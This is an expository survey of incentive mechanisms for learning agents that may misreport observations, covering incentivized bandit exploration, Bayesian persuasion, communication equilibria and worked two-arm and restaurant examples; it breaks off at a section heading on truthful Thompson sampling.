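# Incentive mechanisms for learning agents that can misreport what they observed

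## What these mechanisms assume about observation

An incentive mechanism is a set of rules that gives self-interested parties a reason to do what the designer wants. Economists developed the theory for people such as bidders and sellers. Computer scientists have since extended it to agents that learn by trial and error, both people choosing with the help of an app and programs that learn from rewards. In most of this work, the designer can see the outcome of each trial. The problem is harder when the designer must rely entirely on the agents' reports.

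A service that recommends restaurants learns that a new noodle bar is good only if a diner eats there and says so. The diner may lie, perhaps because a friend owns the place across the street or because the diner wants to keep the queue short. Can the service still guide people to the best restaurants when all its information about restaurants comes from the people it guides?

The service is the *principal*, the party that designs the mechanism and wants information or cooperation from others. The diners are the *agents*. What a diner privately learns from the meal is a *signal*, and what the diner tells the service is a *report*, which may differ from the signal. A signal is *verifiable* if the principal can see or confirm it without relying on the agent's word. A card payment verifies that somebody ate at the noodle bar, but not whether the noodles were good. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible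 Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) lists Netflix, Yelp, TripAdvisor, Amazon and Waze among the services that both advise people and learn from them. It also includes medical trials, where much more is at stake.

### Why the principal needs people to explore

Without the food, this is a *bandit problem*: a repeated choice among actions, or "arms", with unknown rewards, in which the chooser sees only the reward of the arm chosen. The usual yardstick is *regret*, the reward lost compared with always taking the best fixed action. For two arms with mean rewards $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ over $T$ rounds,

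$$R(T) = T \cdot \max(\mu_1, \mu_2) - \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}].$$

A *no-regret agent* is a learner whose average regret per round goes to zero. To achieve this, it must sometimes explore by trying arms that do not currently look best. A visitor who wants one good dinner, however, has no reason to try a restaurant that does not look best.

*Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) gives a small example of what happens if nobody intervenes. Arm 1 looks better in advance, so the first agent picks it and publishes the result. If that result beats what people expect of arm 2, the second agent also picks arm 1, and so does everyone afterwards, though arm 2 may be far better. More generally, when every agent sees the whole history and picks the arm that looks best, the probability that nobody ever tries arm 2 is at least the initial gap between the two arms' expected rewards. Publishing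 everything is therefore a poor policy for learning. It also encourages *free-riding*, where agents use others' discoveries but explore too little themselves.

### Payment and information

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) follows economists in dividing the direct ways of influencing a self-interested agent into two kinds, giving it something tangible and giving it information.

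*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) applies a classic payment scheme, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, to reinforcement learners (programs that learn from rewards which actions to take). Before each step, every agent submits a valuation, which states how much each possible joint action is worth to it. The mechanism picks the joint action with the highest total value and charges each agent the loss that its presence causes the others. In one of the paper's examples, only one of two agents can enter a tunnel to reach a treasure, which is worth 100 to one and 90 to the other. The agent that values it at 100 enters and pays 90, for a net gain of 10. It could not have done better with a different bid, because its bid affects whether it enters but not how much it pays. A mechanism with this property is *incentive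 compatible*, meaning that no agent gains by lying if the others are honest.

Valuations describe what an agent wants, though, not what it saw. Ng and colleagues rely on a shared record of the past. They define each valuation over the joint history, which contains every agent's earlier actions, observations and rewards. Looser forms of payment also depend on knowing what happened. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language-model agents, includes contracts under which a player commits to share part of the benefit it receives when another player gives up some of its own payoff to cooperate. These contracts require someone to be able to tell whether the other player cooperated.

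Money is not always a good incentive. Mansour and colleagues point out that paying patients to join a trial may attract poorer patients, and that discounts attract customers who care about discounts, so the data describe the wrong population. A payment also does not fully make up for a bad medical outcome. These problems motivate interest in mechanisms that use information alone.

Economists call a single exchange of this kind *Bayesian persuasion*. An informed sender commits in advance to a policy for what to tell a receiver. The receiver knows the policy, updates its beliefs after hearing the message, and acts. Lin and colleagues use the standard example of a professor writing recommendation letters. One candidate in three is strong. The company gains 1 by hiring a strong candidate and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 for every student hired. If the letters carry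 no information, the company hires nobody, because it would lose a third of a point per hire on average. If the letters are honest, it hires the strong third. The professor can do better by recommending every strong candidate and slightly under half of the weak ones. Most recommended candidates are then strong, so the company still gains by hiring them, and almost two-thirds of the students get jobs.

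What limits the professor is *obedience*, the condition that an agent told to take an action prefers to take it, given what the advice reveals. Writing $P(s)$ for the probability of state $s$, $\varphi(a \mid s)$ for the chance that the sender recommends action $a$ in that state, and $w(s,a)$ for the receiver's payoff, obedience requires

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\varphi(a \mid s)\,\bigl[w(s,a) - w(s,a')\bigr] \ge 0$$

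for every recommended action $a$ and every alternative $a'$. Averaged over the situations in which the sender would give this advice, following it must do at least as well as anything else.

Lin and colleagues then had reinforcement learners play both the professor and the company. Methods with obedience constraints reached the outcome best for the professor. Without the constraints, the same methods reached the outcome worst for both, in which the company ignores the letters. So obedience matters for learners as well as for the ideal reasoners in the theory. A method from the literature on fully cooperative agents, which passes the receiver's feedback back to the sender, produced honest letters. In these experiments, the sender sees the full state of the world and, during training, the receiver's policy. It also keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth to the receiver, which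 it could hardly learn without the receiver's rewards. Lin and colleagues defend this access as normal practice for training in simulation, where all the data are in one place. That defense is fair for a simulator, but it doesn't apply to a principal whose agents don't reveal their rewards.

### Hiding exploration in good advice

*Incentivized exploration* means getting self-interested agents to try uncertain actions by controlling what they are told. It is persuasion repeated over many rounds, with the principal's knowledge coming from earlier agents. Slivkins sets out the protocol in four steps, which repeat in every round:

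1. The principal chooses a message.
2. A new agent arrives, reads the message and chooses an arm.
3. The agent collects a reward between 0 and 1.
4. The principal observes the arm and the reward.

Each agent knows the principal's policy and its own place in the queue, but nothing else about earlier rounds. The message can be just a recommendation. Slivkins shows that a more elaborate message would not lead agents who reason correctly to choose differently.

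For example, suppose arm 1 has a 60% chance of always giving a reward of 1 and otherwise always gives 0, while arm 2 has an expected reward of 0.5. The first agent takes arm 1, and the principal sees the reward. If the principal publishes it, the second agent tries arm 2 only when arm 1 gave 0, which happens 40% of the time.

Now suppose the principal keeps the result private and recommends whichever arm looks better, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it recommends arm 2 regardless. An agent told to try arm 2 cannot tell whether that arm looks better or the principal is experimenting. Arm 2 looks better with probability 0.4, and following the recommendation then gains 0.5 on average. The principal recommends arm 2 even though arm 1 looks better with probability $0.6\varepsilon$, and following the recommendation then loses 0.5 on average. The recommendation is therefore worth following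 as long as $0.6\varepsilon < 0.4$, or $\varepsilon < 2/3$. With $\varepsilon$ close to that limit, the second agent tries arm 2 almost 80% of the time, which by Slivkins's formula is the most that any message could achieve.

Slivkins's general result replaces these numbers with a condition on the evidence. Let $G$ be the expected advantage of arm 2 over arm 1 given what the principal knows. Agents will follow the recommendations, whatever the principal wishes to explore, if

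$$\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[G \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\{G>0\}}\bigr].$$

In the example, this allows one experiment in fifteen, far fewer than two in three, because the condition must hold for every possible rule for picking the arm to test. The right-hand side of the condition measures how much good advice is available to conceal the experiments.

To run the scheme over many rounds, the principal first has a batch of agents take arm 1. In each later round, with probability $\varepsilon$, the principal lets an ordinary bandit algorithm choose the arm and feeds the reward back to it. Otherwise, the principal recommends the arm that looks best on the evidence from the exploration rounds. Total regret, averaged over the prior, is at most the length of the opening batch plus $1/\varepsilon$ times the bandit algorithm's regret in the rounds it controls. The batch length and $1/\varepsilon$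 both depend on the agents' initial beliefs and can be very large. If no run of results from arm 1 could make arm 2 look better, no obedient scheme will get anyone to try arm 2.

### The fourth step

The bandit algorithm uses the observed reward to learn which arms are good. The agents' willingness to comply also depends on that reward, because they follow occasional experiments only if they believe the rest of the advice reflects what earlier agents experienced. If the first agent's report in the example were unrelated to arm 1's reward, a recommendation of arm 2 would give the second agent no information, and the second agent would go back to arm 1.

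The terminology makes this easy to miss. In work on incentivized exploration, a recommendation policy is "Bayesian incentive-compatible" when agents want to follow it. This property is obedience, which concerns step 2. It gives agents no reason to be truthful at step 4, where the model contains no report for them to falsify. Slivkins's agents have no reason to lie, since each acts once, keeps its reward and leaves, but this only makes them indifferent, so any outside stake in what they report will sway them. Agents that return, compete with one another or are paid according to what they report ordinarily have such stakes.

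The assumption is common throughout the literature. Mansour and colleagues state that the planner observes everything that happens in a round. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) has the platform show each consumer a preselected set of past ratings instead of a recommendation. It states explicitly that the "observed" reward corresponds to the consumer leaving a rating. This design would pass a false rating on unchanged to the consumers who read it. The March 2026 version of the paper lists reward-dependent bias in reporting as an unstudied extension, even in the standard model.

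*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) keeps step 4 but relaxes the assumption that the principal knows everything the agents know. In its example, arm 1 has a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Half of the agents, chosen at random, privately see the full history. Once arm 1 has given a reward above 0.4, an informed agent will refuse to try arm 2. If the principal could identify the informed agents, it would explore through the others. Because it can't, it has no way to recommend arm 2 that every agent would accept, and regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper recovers low regret in this example by using more general messages and requiring only that agents avoid plainly inferior actions. The result still bears on misreporting,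 because an agent that alone knows its action's reward also has information that the principal can get only from that agent.

### What an agent can misreport

Several papers allow agents to lie, and it matters whether an agent can misstate its own characteristics, the action it took, or the outcome it saw.

Most of the work concerns agents who can misreport their own characteristics. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) considers diners of different types, such as vegans and meat-lovers, and shows that a reward can be uninformative unless the agent's type is known. In one example, a reward of 3 from the first action is equally likely to come from one type of agent in one state of the world or from the other type in the other state, so a principal who sees only the reward learns nothing. If the principal asks for the type after making its recommendation,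 agents can lie but gain nothing by it, because the answer comes too late to affect what they get. *Exploration and Incentivizing Participation in Randomized Trials* (2022) divides a patient's type into a public part, which determines the chances of each medical outcome, and a private part, which the patient reports and which determines how much the patient minds each outcome. The medical data can therefore still be interpreted when a patient lies about the private part.

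The problem is worse when the principal acts on the characteristics that agents claim. *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (2025) finds that existing algorithms perform poorly when agents misreport their own circumstances, and fixes this with a method that solves a small optimization problem at each step to keep honesty worthwhile. In *COBRA* (2025), each agent puts forward an option and may exaggerate its features to be chosen more often. The principal sees the reward, which depends on the true features, and can therefore check the claims against it. This check is not available when the agents also report the outcome.

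Misreported actions become a concern when agents stay for many rounds. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) studies a group of agents who face the same bandit problem repeatedly and can pool their findings, such as hospitals running a joint trial or language-model agents working on similar tasks. Each agent would like the others to do the exploring. Under the paper's mechanism, agents first reveal which arms they played, and only those who played their assigned arm see the others' rewards. If rewards were revealed first, an agent could play the arm that looked best, collect the others' findings and then leave. When actions are revealed first, no agent gains by deviating alone. If the group runs a standard bandit algorithm, each member's regret falls roughly in proportion to the size of the group.

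Lies about the outcome itself are the least studied. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) comes close to studying them. Its arms are strategic, and each may keep part of the reward it generates but cannot pass on more than it has. The paper's mechanism has an equilibrium in which every arm discloses as much as possible and the learner secures the second-highest average reward among the arms, much as the seller in a second-price auction collects the second-highest bid.

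### Withholding and forging

That restriction separates two different problems. In the first, an agent has evidence that it can hide but not fake, such as a signed receipt. In the second, an agent can freely make statements that carry no proof, such as "the noodles were excellent."

When agents can hide evidence but not alter it, the problem is fairly tractable, because others can see that an agent has stayed silent. Immorlica and colleagues, in their paper on selective disclosure, link this case to early 1980s economics research on sellers who choose which facts to reveal but cannot change them. In these models, sellers tend to disclose what they know. The seller with the best product reveals its quality, buyers conclude that anyone still silent has something worse, the next-best seller then prefers to reveal too, and so on. If sellers could invent the facts, all of them would claim the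 top quality and buyers would learn nothing.

Barnea and colleagues study the tractable case, in which agents can withhold records of their actions and rewards but not forge them. They assume these records are verifiable, for instance because the environment signs them. Their mechanism depends heavily on this assumption. When an agent withholds its reward, the group can tell and stops sharing with it. If an agent could invent a reward, it could send the others false data while appearing to be a loyal member.

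One step of Barnea and colleagues' analysis does rely on statements that agents cannot prove. To make the arrangement hold up even after an agent has cheated, they have every agent say at the start of each round whether it knows of any past deviation. An agent cannot prove that it knows of none, because no signature can show that a message was never sent. The step works because at least two agents witness any deviation, so neither gains by denying what the other will reveal. An agent that observes something alone, such as a diner eating a bowl of noodles, has no second witness to keep its report honest. Barnea and colleagues name relaxing the assumption of verifiable signals as an open direction with "significant challenges", since agents could then misreport what they observed.

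When the outcome itself is known only from agents' reports, the pessimistic view is that mechanisms of this kind fail, because false reports corrupt the record from which they learn. Others argue that the principal can choose decision rules under which a lie gains nothing, that it can reward and penalize agents by comparing their reports with one another without ever knowing the truth, as in peer prediction, or that it must spend resources checking some reports against the truth (spot checks). They disagree mainly about what the agents are like: whether agents that learn by trial and error settle on honesty or on some other stable habit, whether they share errors or collude so that agreement among them proves little, and whether language models respond to such rewards as the theory requires.

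## How false reports break mechanisms built on observed outcomes

Incentivized exploration relies on outcomes both to learn and to make its advice worth following, so a false report damages the principal's data and makes the principal's recommendations less credible.

### A two-arm example

Suppose arm 1's reward is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and arm 2's reward is independently 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Each arm keeps the same reward throughout. Arm 1 has the higher expected reward (0.5 versus 0.4), so agent 1 chooses it and reports the reward it received. The principal sends agent 2 to arm 2 if the report is 0.2, and with probability $q$ if the report is 0.8.

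If agent 1 is honest, an agent 2 that hears "take arm 2" can work out what arm 1 is worth on average when the principal gives this advice. Obedience requires that arm 2 be at least as good:

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8q}{1+q} \le 0.4, \quad\text{so}\quad q \le \tfrac12.$$

With $q$ at this limit, agent 2 tries arm 2 three times out of four.

Now suppose each report is false with chance $\lambda$, so that agent 1 says 0.2 after getting 0.8, or the reverse, and suppose everyone knows $\lambda$. A report of 0.2 then means that arm 1 is worth $0.2+0.6\lambda$ on average, and a report of 0.8 means $0.8-0.6\lambda$. The limit becomes

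$$q \le \frac{0.2-0.6\lambda}{0.4-0.6\lambda}.$$

| Chance that a report is false | Largest $q$ that agent 2 will accept | Chance that agent 2 tries arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 64% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 50% |
| above 1/3 | none | 0% |

Exploration declines slowly as false reports become more common, then stops once more than a third of reports are false. Beyond that point, arm 1 looks better to agent 2 than arm 2 even after a report of 0.2, so no message from the principal could persuade agent 2 to try arm 2.

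A principal that doesn't know about the lies does much worse, because it leaves $q$ at one half. If agents know that one report in ten is false, they value arm 1 at 0.42 whenever the principal recommends arm 2, so they always ignore that recommendation. Exploration falls from 75% to zero at an error rate that an informed principal could have handled easily. If the agents don't know about the lies either, they keep following the advice and lose 0.02 on average each time the principal recommends arm 2.

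Once agents have tried both arms and reported honestly, the principal can send everyone after them to the better arm, for an average reward of 0.7. If one report in five is false on each arm, the principal can average at most 0.6 using a single report from each. Never exploring would give 0.5, so the false reports halve the benefit of exploring.

More reports can fix this problem if the errors are independent. When 40% of reports are false, one report of 0.2 doesn't make arm 2 attractive, but two do, because they lower arm 1's expected reward to about 0.38. Honest mistakes may well be independent, but lies that many agents tell for the same reason are not, so whether more reports help depends on why agents lie.

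### Reasons to lie

An agent may want others to explore for its benefit. Suppose agent 1 got 0.8 from arm 1 and will return once, after agent 2, when the principal will tell it what agent 2 found. Arm 2 has a 0.4 probability of being better, in which case agent 1 gains 0.2 by switching to it. If agent 1 reports honestly, agent 2 tries arm 2 half the time, and agent 1's expected gain is 0.04. If it reports 0.2 instead, agent 2 always tries arm 2, and the expected gain is 0.08. Agent 1 would also want agent 2 to explore if it had really got 0.2, so it reports 0.2 in both cases. The report then carries no information, and if agent 2 understands this, it takes arm 1. Agents can benefit from free-riding even when nobody lies. Barnea and colleagues cite a result that a free-rider's total regret can stay bounded however long the problem lasts.

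An agent could also tell the same lie to help others. Suppose agent 2 is the only agent the principal would send to explore arm 2. By reporting 0.2 instead of 0.8, agent 1 lowers agent 2's reward by 0.2 on average and raises each later user's reward by 0.04 on average. If agent 1 cared equally about everybody, it would lie whenever more than five users came after agent 2. The false report doesn't harm these later users, because arm 2's reward is either higher than both possible rewards of arm 1 or lower than both.

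Other agents lie to influence how the mechanism treats them. A patient may conceal part of a medical history to avoid an unfamiliar drug, and the agents in *COBRA* exaggerate their options' features to be chosen more often. An agent has this motive only if its report can affect a later decision about it, such as a patient's second dose. A diner who reports on a meal and never returns has no such reason to lie.

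### Reviewers who hide or blur their experiences

Bénabou and Vellodi (2025) show in *(Pro-)Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure* that kindness toward later users systematically distorts reports. They model three diners who arrive in turn at a restaurant of unknown quality. Each diner decides selfishly whether to eat there, but afterwards cares about the diners still to come. Some diners have no opportunity to leave a review. The others can review honestly or stay silent, but cannot fake an experience.

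The second diner has no reason to hide anything, since only the third diner will use the review. The first diner, however, may want to hide a slightly disappointing meal. After such a meal, the best guess may be that the restaurant isn't worth the price. A second visit could still produce information that helps the third diner, but an honest review would discourage the second diner from going, so the first diner says nothing. After a terrible meal, another visit isn't worth the price to anyone, so the first diner posts the bad review. After a meal that leaves the restaurant looking worthwhile, an honest review does no harm. In equilibrium, diners therefore conceal moderately bad experiences and disclose everything else.

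Concealment works only because some diners are silent for innocent reasons. If everyone could review easily, readers would treat silence as bad news and stay away. If hardly anyone could, the second diner would probably leave no review to correct the first diner's omission, and the third would be more likely to choose badly. Diners therefore hide the widest range of experiences when the share who can review easily is somewhere in between, so subsidizing reviews can lead reviewers to hide more of what they saw. Bénabou and Vellodi cite surveys in which only about one consumer in ten regularly leaves reviews, which gives platforms a reason to consider such subsidies.

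Smirnov and Starkov (2024), in *Designing Social Learning*, study reviewers who can write anything they like, in a model with an unlimited sequence of consumers. In one illustration, a good product is worth 3, a bad one is worth 0, and the price is 1, so people buy if they think the product has at least a one-in-three chance of being good. Smirnov and Starkov first assume that reviewers can commit in advance to a reviewing policy, as if they followed a social norm. Under the best policy, reviewers report very good and very bad experiences truthfully and give all moderate ones the same vague review, which leaves the next consumer exactly indifferent about buying.

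Pooling must include some mildly good experiences as well as mildly bad ones, or a vague review would persuade nobody to buy. Suppose a reviewer believes that the product falls short of the buying threshold by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Giving the same vague review to all experiences within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold gets the next consumer to buy in cases where an honest review would have ended the experiment, and the gain is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Later consumers lose because they act on slightly wrong beliefs. Both the chance of a mistake and the resulting harm are proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the loss is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The gain therefore exceeds the loss when the band is narrow enough.

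Without commitment, reviews of better meals become imprecise too. Readers know that "worth a try" covers some disappointing meals, so they discount it. A diner who had a somewhat better meal must then choose between a phrase that undersells it and a stronger phrase that oversells it. As a result, the stronger phrase also covers a range of experiences, and so does the one above it. In the three-period version, readers learn only a range even when the experience was excellent, although reviewer and reader want the same thing in that case. Welfare is lower than under the best norm. In the unlimited version, fully truthful reviews are possible at a given point only if people expect learning to stop afterwards.

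Smirnov and Starkov relate their result to evidence from the review site Trustpilot that people are most likely to write after very good or very bad experiences. This pattern is weak support for the theory, because writing takes effort and people may not bother when they have little to say. Bénabou and Vellodi counter that effort alone has trouble explaining why unreported experiences are negative on average.

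These results are partly reassuring for a principal. Only the extreme reports survive, but they are enough to identify a terrible restaurant. Reviewers also blur their reviews because nobody else is arranging exploration, and they would have less reason to do so if they trusted the principal to keep sending people to uncertain restaurants. But a principal that treats blurred reviews as accurate and adds its own hidden experiments will explore too much and, as in the two-arm example, miscalculate which recommendations agents will follow.

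### Standard algorithms under misreported contexts

The clearest negative results on existing algorithms concern agents who lie about themselves. Hu and Duan, in *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts*, consider a sequence of agents who each have a private *context*, a short list of numbers that determines how well each arm suits them. The principal publishes the past data and its rule for choosing arms. Each agent then reports a context, which may be false, and receives an arm. If agent $t$ has true context $x_t$ and gets arm $a$, the reward is

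$$r_t = x_t^\top \theta_a + \eta_t,$$

where $\theta_a$ is an unknown list of weights for the arm and $\eta_t$ is noise. Their motivating case is an adaptive trial for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, in which patients might misstate a history of allergies or anemia to avoid a less established drug.

In this model, the principal still observes every reward, and the reward depends on the true context. Only the reported context is false, but that is enough to make both standard families of low-regret algorithms fail.

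The first family of algorithms uses upper confidence bounds (UCB), adding an uncertainty bonus to each arm's estimated reward and picking the arm with the highest total. The published data fully determine which arm the algorithm picks for each reported context. An agent can therefore work out which context to report so that it gets the arm that currently looks best, and the exploration that a truthful report would have triggered never happens. In the worst case, regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

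Thompson sampling is harder to game because it randomizes, choosing each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data. Hu and Duan use a picture to explain why an agent can still gain by lying. With three arms, the current estimates of the arms' weights are the corners of a triangle. Any random choice among the arms is a point inside the triangle, closer to the corners of the more probable arms. Thompson sampling assigns a point to each context that an agent might report. The agent's true context is a direction, and its expected reward increases with how far the assigned point lies in that direction. In the example, the point for context 1 lies further along context 2's direction than context 2's own point does, so an agent with context 2 gains by claiming context 1.

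This happens when the algorithm is less certain about one context than about another and so experiments more on the agents who report it. In the numerical example in the full version of the paper, both kinds of agent believe that arm 1 is better for them. An honest agent with context 2 gets arm 1 with probability 0.62, but by claiming context 1 it can raise this to 0.76. (The prior that the paper states would give 0.83 and 0.92 instead, but the incentive is the same.)

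False reports can also lead to more false reports. Suppose five agents in six have context 1, for whom the mean reward is 0.6 from arm 1 and −0.5 from arm 2. For the rest, who have context 2, it is 0.3 from arm 1 and 0.9 from arm 2. These illustrative numbers satisfy the conditions of Hu and Duan's proof. Agents with context 2 start out believing that arm 1 is better for them, so they all claim context 1. The algorithm therefore treats all agents as one population, in which arm 1 averages 0.55 and arm 2 averages −0.27. It gets no data labeled as context 2, so nothing corrects the initial belief about how that context differs. Later agents with context 2 read the published estimates, still think arm 1 is better, and lie again. Hu and Duan prove that, with positive probability, this never ends. In that case, each later agent with context 2 loses 0.6 by getting arm 1 instead of arm 2, and the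 average regret stays at 0.1 per round.

Some older algorithms give agents no reason to lie. Explore-then-commit, for example, tries the arms in a fixed rotation and then gives each agent the arm that looks best for it. The reported context has no effect during the rotation, and afterwards an agent that lied would only hurt itself. However, regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\ln T$ for Thompson sampling with honest agents. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 compared with about 14.

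The proofs are evidence by analogy about false reports of outcomes, since the lies in them come before treatment and concern the agent. This distinction is less clear in a trial with several doses. Hu and Duan's examples include patients who misreport nausea, which can be both an outcome of the last treatment and information that determines the next.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

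Work from 2026 examines simpler cases in which agents hold information that the principal lacks, which Chakarov and colleagues call two-sided information asymmetry. In their example, half the agents have privately seen the history, so once arm 1 has yielded more than 0.4, no recommendation of arm 2 is acceptable to every agent.

The principal can still recommend arm 2 repeatedly until an uninformed agent accepts, which takes a constant number of rounds on average. If every agent has seen the history, no mechanism works. Agents stay with arm 1 whenever it yields more than 0.4, and the average loss stays at 0.072 per round.

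Repeating the recommendation works only because the principal can see when an agent takes arm 2 and what reward it gets, so it knows when to stop. If the principal had only reports, an informed agent could take arm 1 but report that it took arm 2 and got nothing. The principal would then drop arm 2 without anyone having tried it. Chakarov and colleagues also construct a case in which the principal can achieve low regret if agents avoid every inferior action, but not if agents tolerate small losses, as drivers do when they won't change route to save a minute.

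The principal can also know more than the agents. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Returning Agents*, Ai and Xu study an agency that coordinates contractors who catch invasive Burmese pythons in the Florida Everglades. The agency sees all the survey results, while each contractor sees only its own. When they disagree about where to search, the agency can pay the contractor a bonus to search where the agency wants. Ai and Xu show that always paying can be wasteful, because a contractor that keeps searching its preferred area will often discover its mistake and change its mind without a bonus. Their proposed policy randomizes between waiting and paying. In their experiments, it greatly reduced payments while keeping regret close to optimal, but its theoretical advantage is still a conjecture.

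The agency can predict when a contractor will change its mind because it knows what the contractor has found. If contractors reported their own catches, bonuses designed to overcome honest disagreement would give them a reason to fake disagreement. A contractor could exaggerate its success in its favorite area, appear hard to persuade and keep collecting the bonuses.

### How far the argument reaches

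These results concern particular designs. In the two-arm example, a principal that knows the rate of false reports can lower $q$ and keep exploring until that rate reaches one third. Hu and Duan's negative results cover algorithms that were not designed to handle lying, and their paper also gives a truthful variant of Thompson sampling. A mechanism can still work even when the lies are about the reward itself. Ben Yahmed and colleagues study arms that can understate their rewards but not overstate them, and under their mechanism the learner's regret against the second-best arm grows only logarithmically. Their problem is easier than the restaurant problem because the arms cannot overstate.

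Keeping outcomes private can help by encouraging experimentation. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) analyzes players who see one another's actions but not the results. When a player keeps using a risky arm, the others can't tell whether it has succeeded or is still being tested. Each player experiments more because doing so can encourage others to experiment, and in equilibrium there is always more experimentation than when results are public. Free-riding no longer causes too little experimentation, though there may be too much. A player who knows that the risky arm is good also has no incentive to lie about it. This result depends on actions being public, so it would not help a principal that must rely on agents' reports of their own actions.

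A general proof of failure would have to rule out fixes like the following one for the two-arm example with a returning agent. Agent 1, the returning agent, lied because a report of 0.2 guaranteed that it would learn about arm 2, while a report of 0.8 gave it only an even chance. Suppose the principal still sends agent 2 to arm 2 exactly as before, but after a report of 0.2 it tells agent 1 the result only half the time. Agent 1 now has an even chance of learning about arm 2 whatever it reports, so it gains nothing by lying. The principal still gets its experiment without paying anyone. But agent 1 gains nothing from honesty either, so even a slight outside interest in the report, such as concern for later users, could lead it to lie again.

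## Choosing decision rules under which lying gains nothing

In the fix for the returning agent, the principal removed the gain from lying by changing only what it would tell the agent after each report, without paying anyone or checking anything. The general economic theory of such rules starts from Myerson's *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982). In Myerson's model, agents hold private information and choose their own actions, so the principal needs them to be both honest and obedient.

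As Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024) note in *Interacting mechanisms*, Myerson's paper is best known for a version of the *revelation principle*. A principal can reach any outcome of an elaborate exchange of messages by instead asking each agent for a private report, sending each a private recommendation, and making it worthwhile to be honest and obey. If agents would have lied in a predictable way under the elaborate rules, the principal can apply the same distortion to their honest reports, so they gain nothing by lying. For this to work, the principal must commit to its rule in advance.

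When honesty and obedience are each agent's best response to the honesty and obedience of the others, the result is a *communication equilibrium*. Let $U_i(s, r, f)$ be the expected payoff of agent $i$ if it saw signal $s$, reports $r$, and then uses a rule $f$ to turn each recommendation into an action. A communication equilibrium requires

$$U_i(s, s, \text{obey}) \ge U_i(s, r, f) \quad\text{for every } s,\ r \text{ and } f.$$

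When the agent reports honestly ($r = s$), this constraint is the obedience condition. When the agent follows the advice it gets ($f = \text{obey}$), the constraint rules out lying. It must also hold when an agent lies and then disobeys, which economists call a *double deviation*.

### Lying and then disobeying

Suppose one of two restaurants, A and B, serves spicy food tonight and the other serves mild food. Each is equally likely to be the spicy one, and only the recommendation service knows which is. A diner has learned from an earlier meal whether spicy food agrees with them. A meal that agrees with the diner is worth 1, and any other meal is worth 0.

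The service sends diners who report that they can eat spicy food to the spicy restaurant. It needs more data on restaurant A, so it sends everyone else there. A diner who can eat only mild food has four options:

| What the mild-food diner does | Chance of a meal that agrees |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly and goes to A as advised | 50% |
| Reports honestly and goes to B | 50% |
| Claims to eat spicy food and follows the advice | 0% |
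| Claims to eat spicy food and goes to the other restaurant | 100% |

A principal that tested for lies and disobedience separately would find nothing wrong with this rule. Lying benefits the diner because it gets them better information, which they can use by doing the opposite of what the service recommends.

The service can solve the problem by making its advice equally accurate for both groups. If the advice were more accurate for one group, members of the other would pretend to belong to that group and do the opposite of what the service recommends. The service can still experiment, for instance by sending the same share of each group to A whatever A is serving. It could also deliver the meals itself, so that a mild-food diner who lied would receive a spicy meal and be unable to swap it.

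### When reports and hidden actions recur

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends this analysis to a relationship that lasts many periods. In each period, the agent privately learns its current *type*, which can include its abilities, preferences and beliefs, and the quality of its information. It reports a type, and the mechanism determines which actions to permit and which to recommend. The agent may then receive another private signal before choosing an action that the principal may not see. A public outcome follows, and the mechanism can use the report and the outcome to determine what to offer the agent next.

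The agent can now plan lies and disobedience over many periods. Tian proves that the principal doesn't have to examine every such plan. It is enough to rule out deviations that last one period, provided that the principal values each lie correctly. Let $V_t(\tau)$ be what an agent of type $\tau$ expects from period $t$ onward if it is honest and obedient. Omitting the public history, the condition on reports is

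$$V_t(\tau) \ge \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_t + r_t + \delta V_{t+1} \mid \hat\tau, a\bigr]\Bigr] \quad\text{for every possible report } \hat\tau,$$

where $u_t$ is the agent's own payoff, $r_t$ is any reward from the principal and $\delta$ is the weight on the next period. The maximum over $a$ is there to catch double deviations, since it values each false report together with the best hidden action that could follow it. The principal must also make obedience worthwhile after an honest report, and its later decisions must deliver the future value it has promised. If the relationship never ends, the proof also requires that payoffs in the distant future count for little.

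A principal that can make promises about the future can use more decision rules without making lying profitable. Suppose the diner in the example eats on two days, and chance decides anew each day which restaurant is spicy. Today, the service gives accurate advice to spicy-food diners and sends mild-food diners to A. Tomorrow, it does the reverse. A mild-food diner who lies today gets a suitable meal for certain instead of half the time, but loses exactly as much tomorrow, when the service gives useful advice only to those who reported that they eat mild food. If the diner values tomorrow's meal at 90% of today's, tomorrow's loss is slightly too small to deter the lie. The service can remove the remaining incentive to lie by making today's advice to spicy-food diners correct only 95% of the time. Without a second day, it would have to reduce that accuracy to 50%, the same as for mild-food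 diners.

The principal can base rewards and future permissions on a hidden action only if the action affects the public outcome. Otherwise, only the agent's own stake in the action can make it obey. Tian also shows that when the mechanism assigns the action directly, the incentives need to ensure only honesty, not obedience.

### Truthful Thompson sampling

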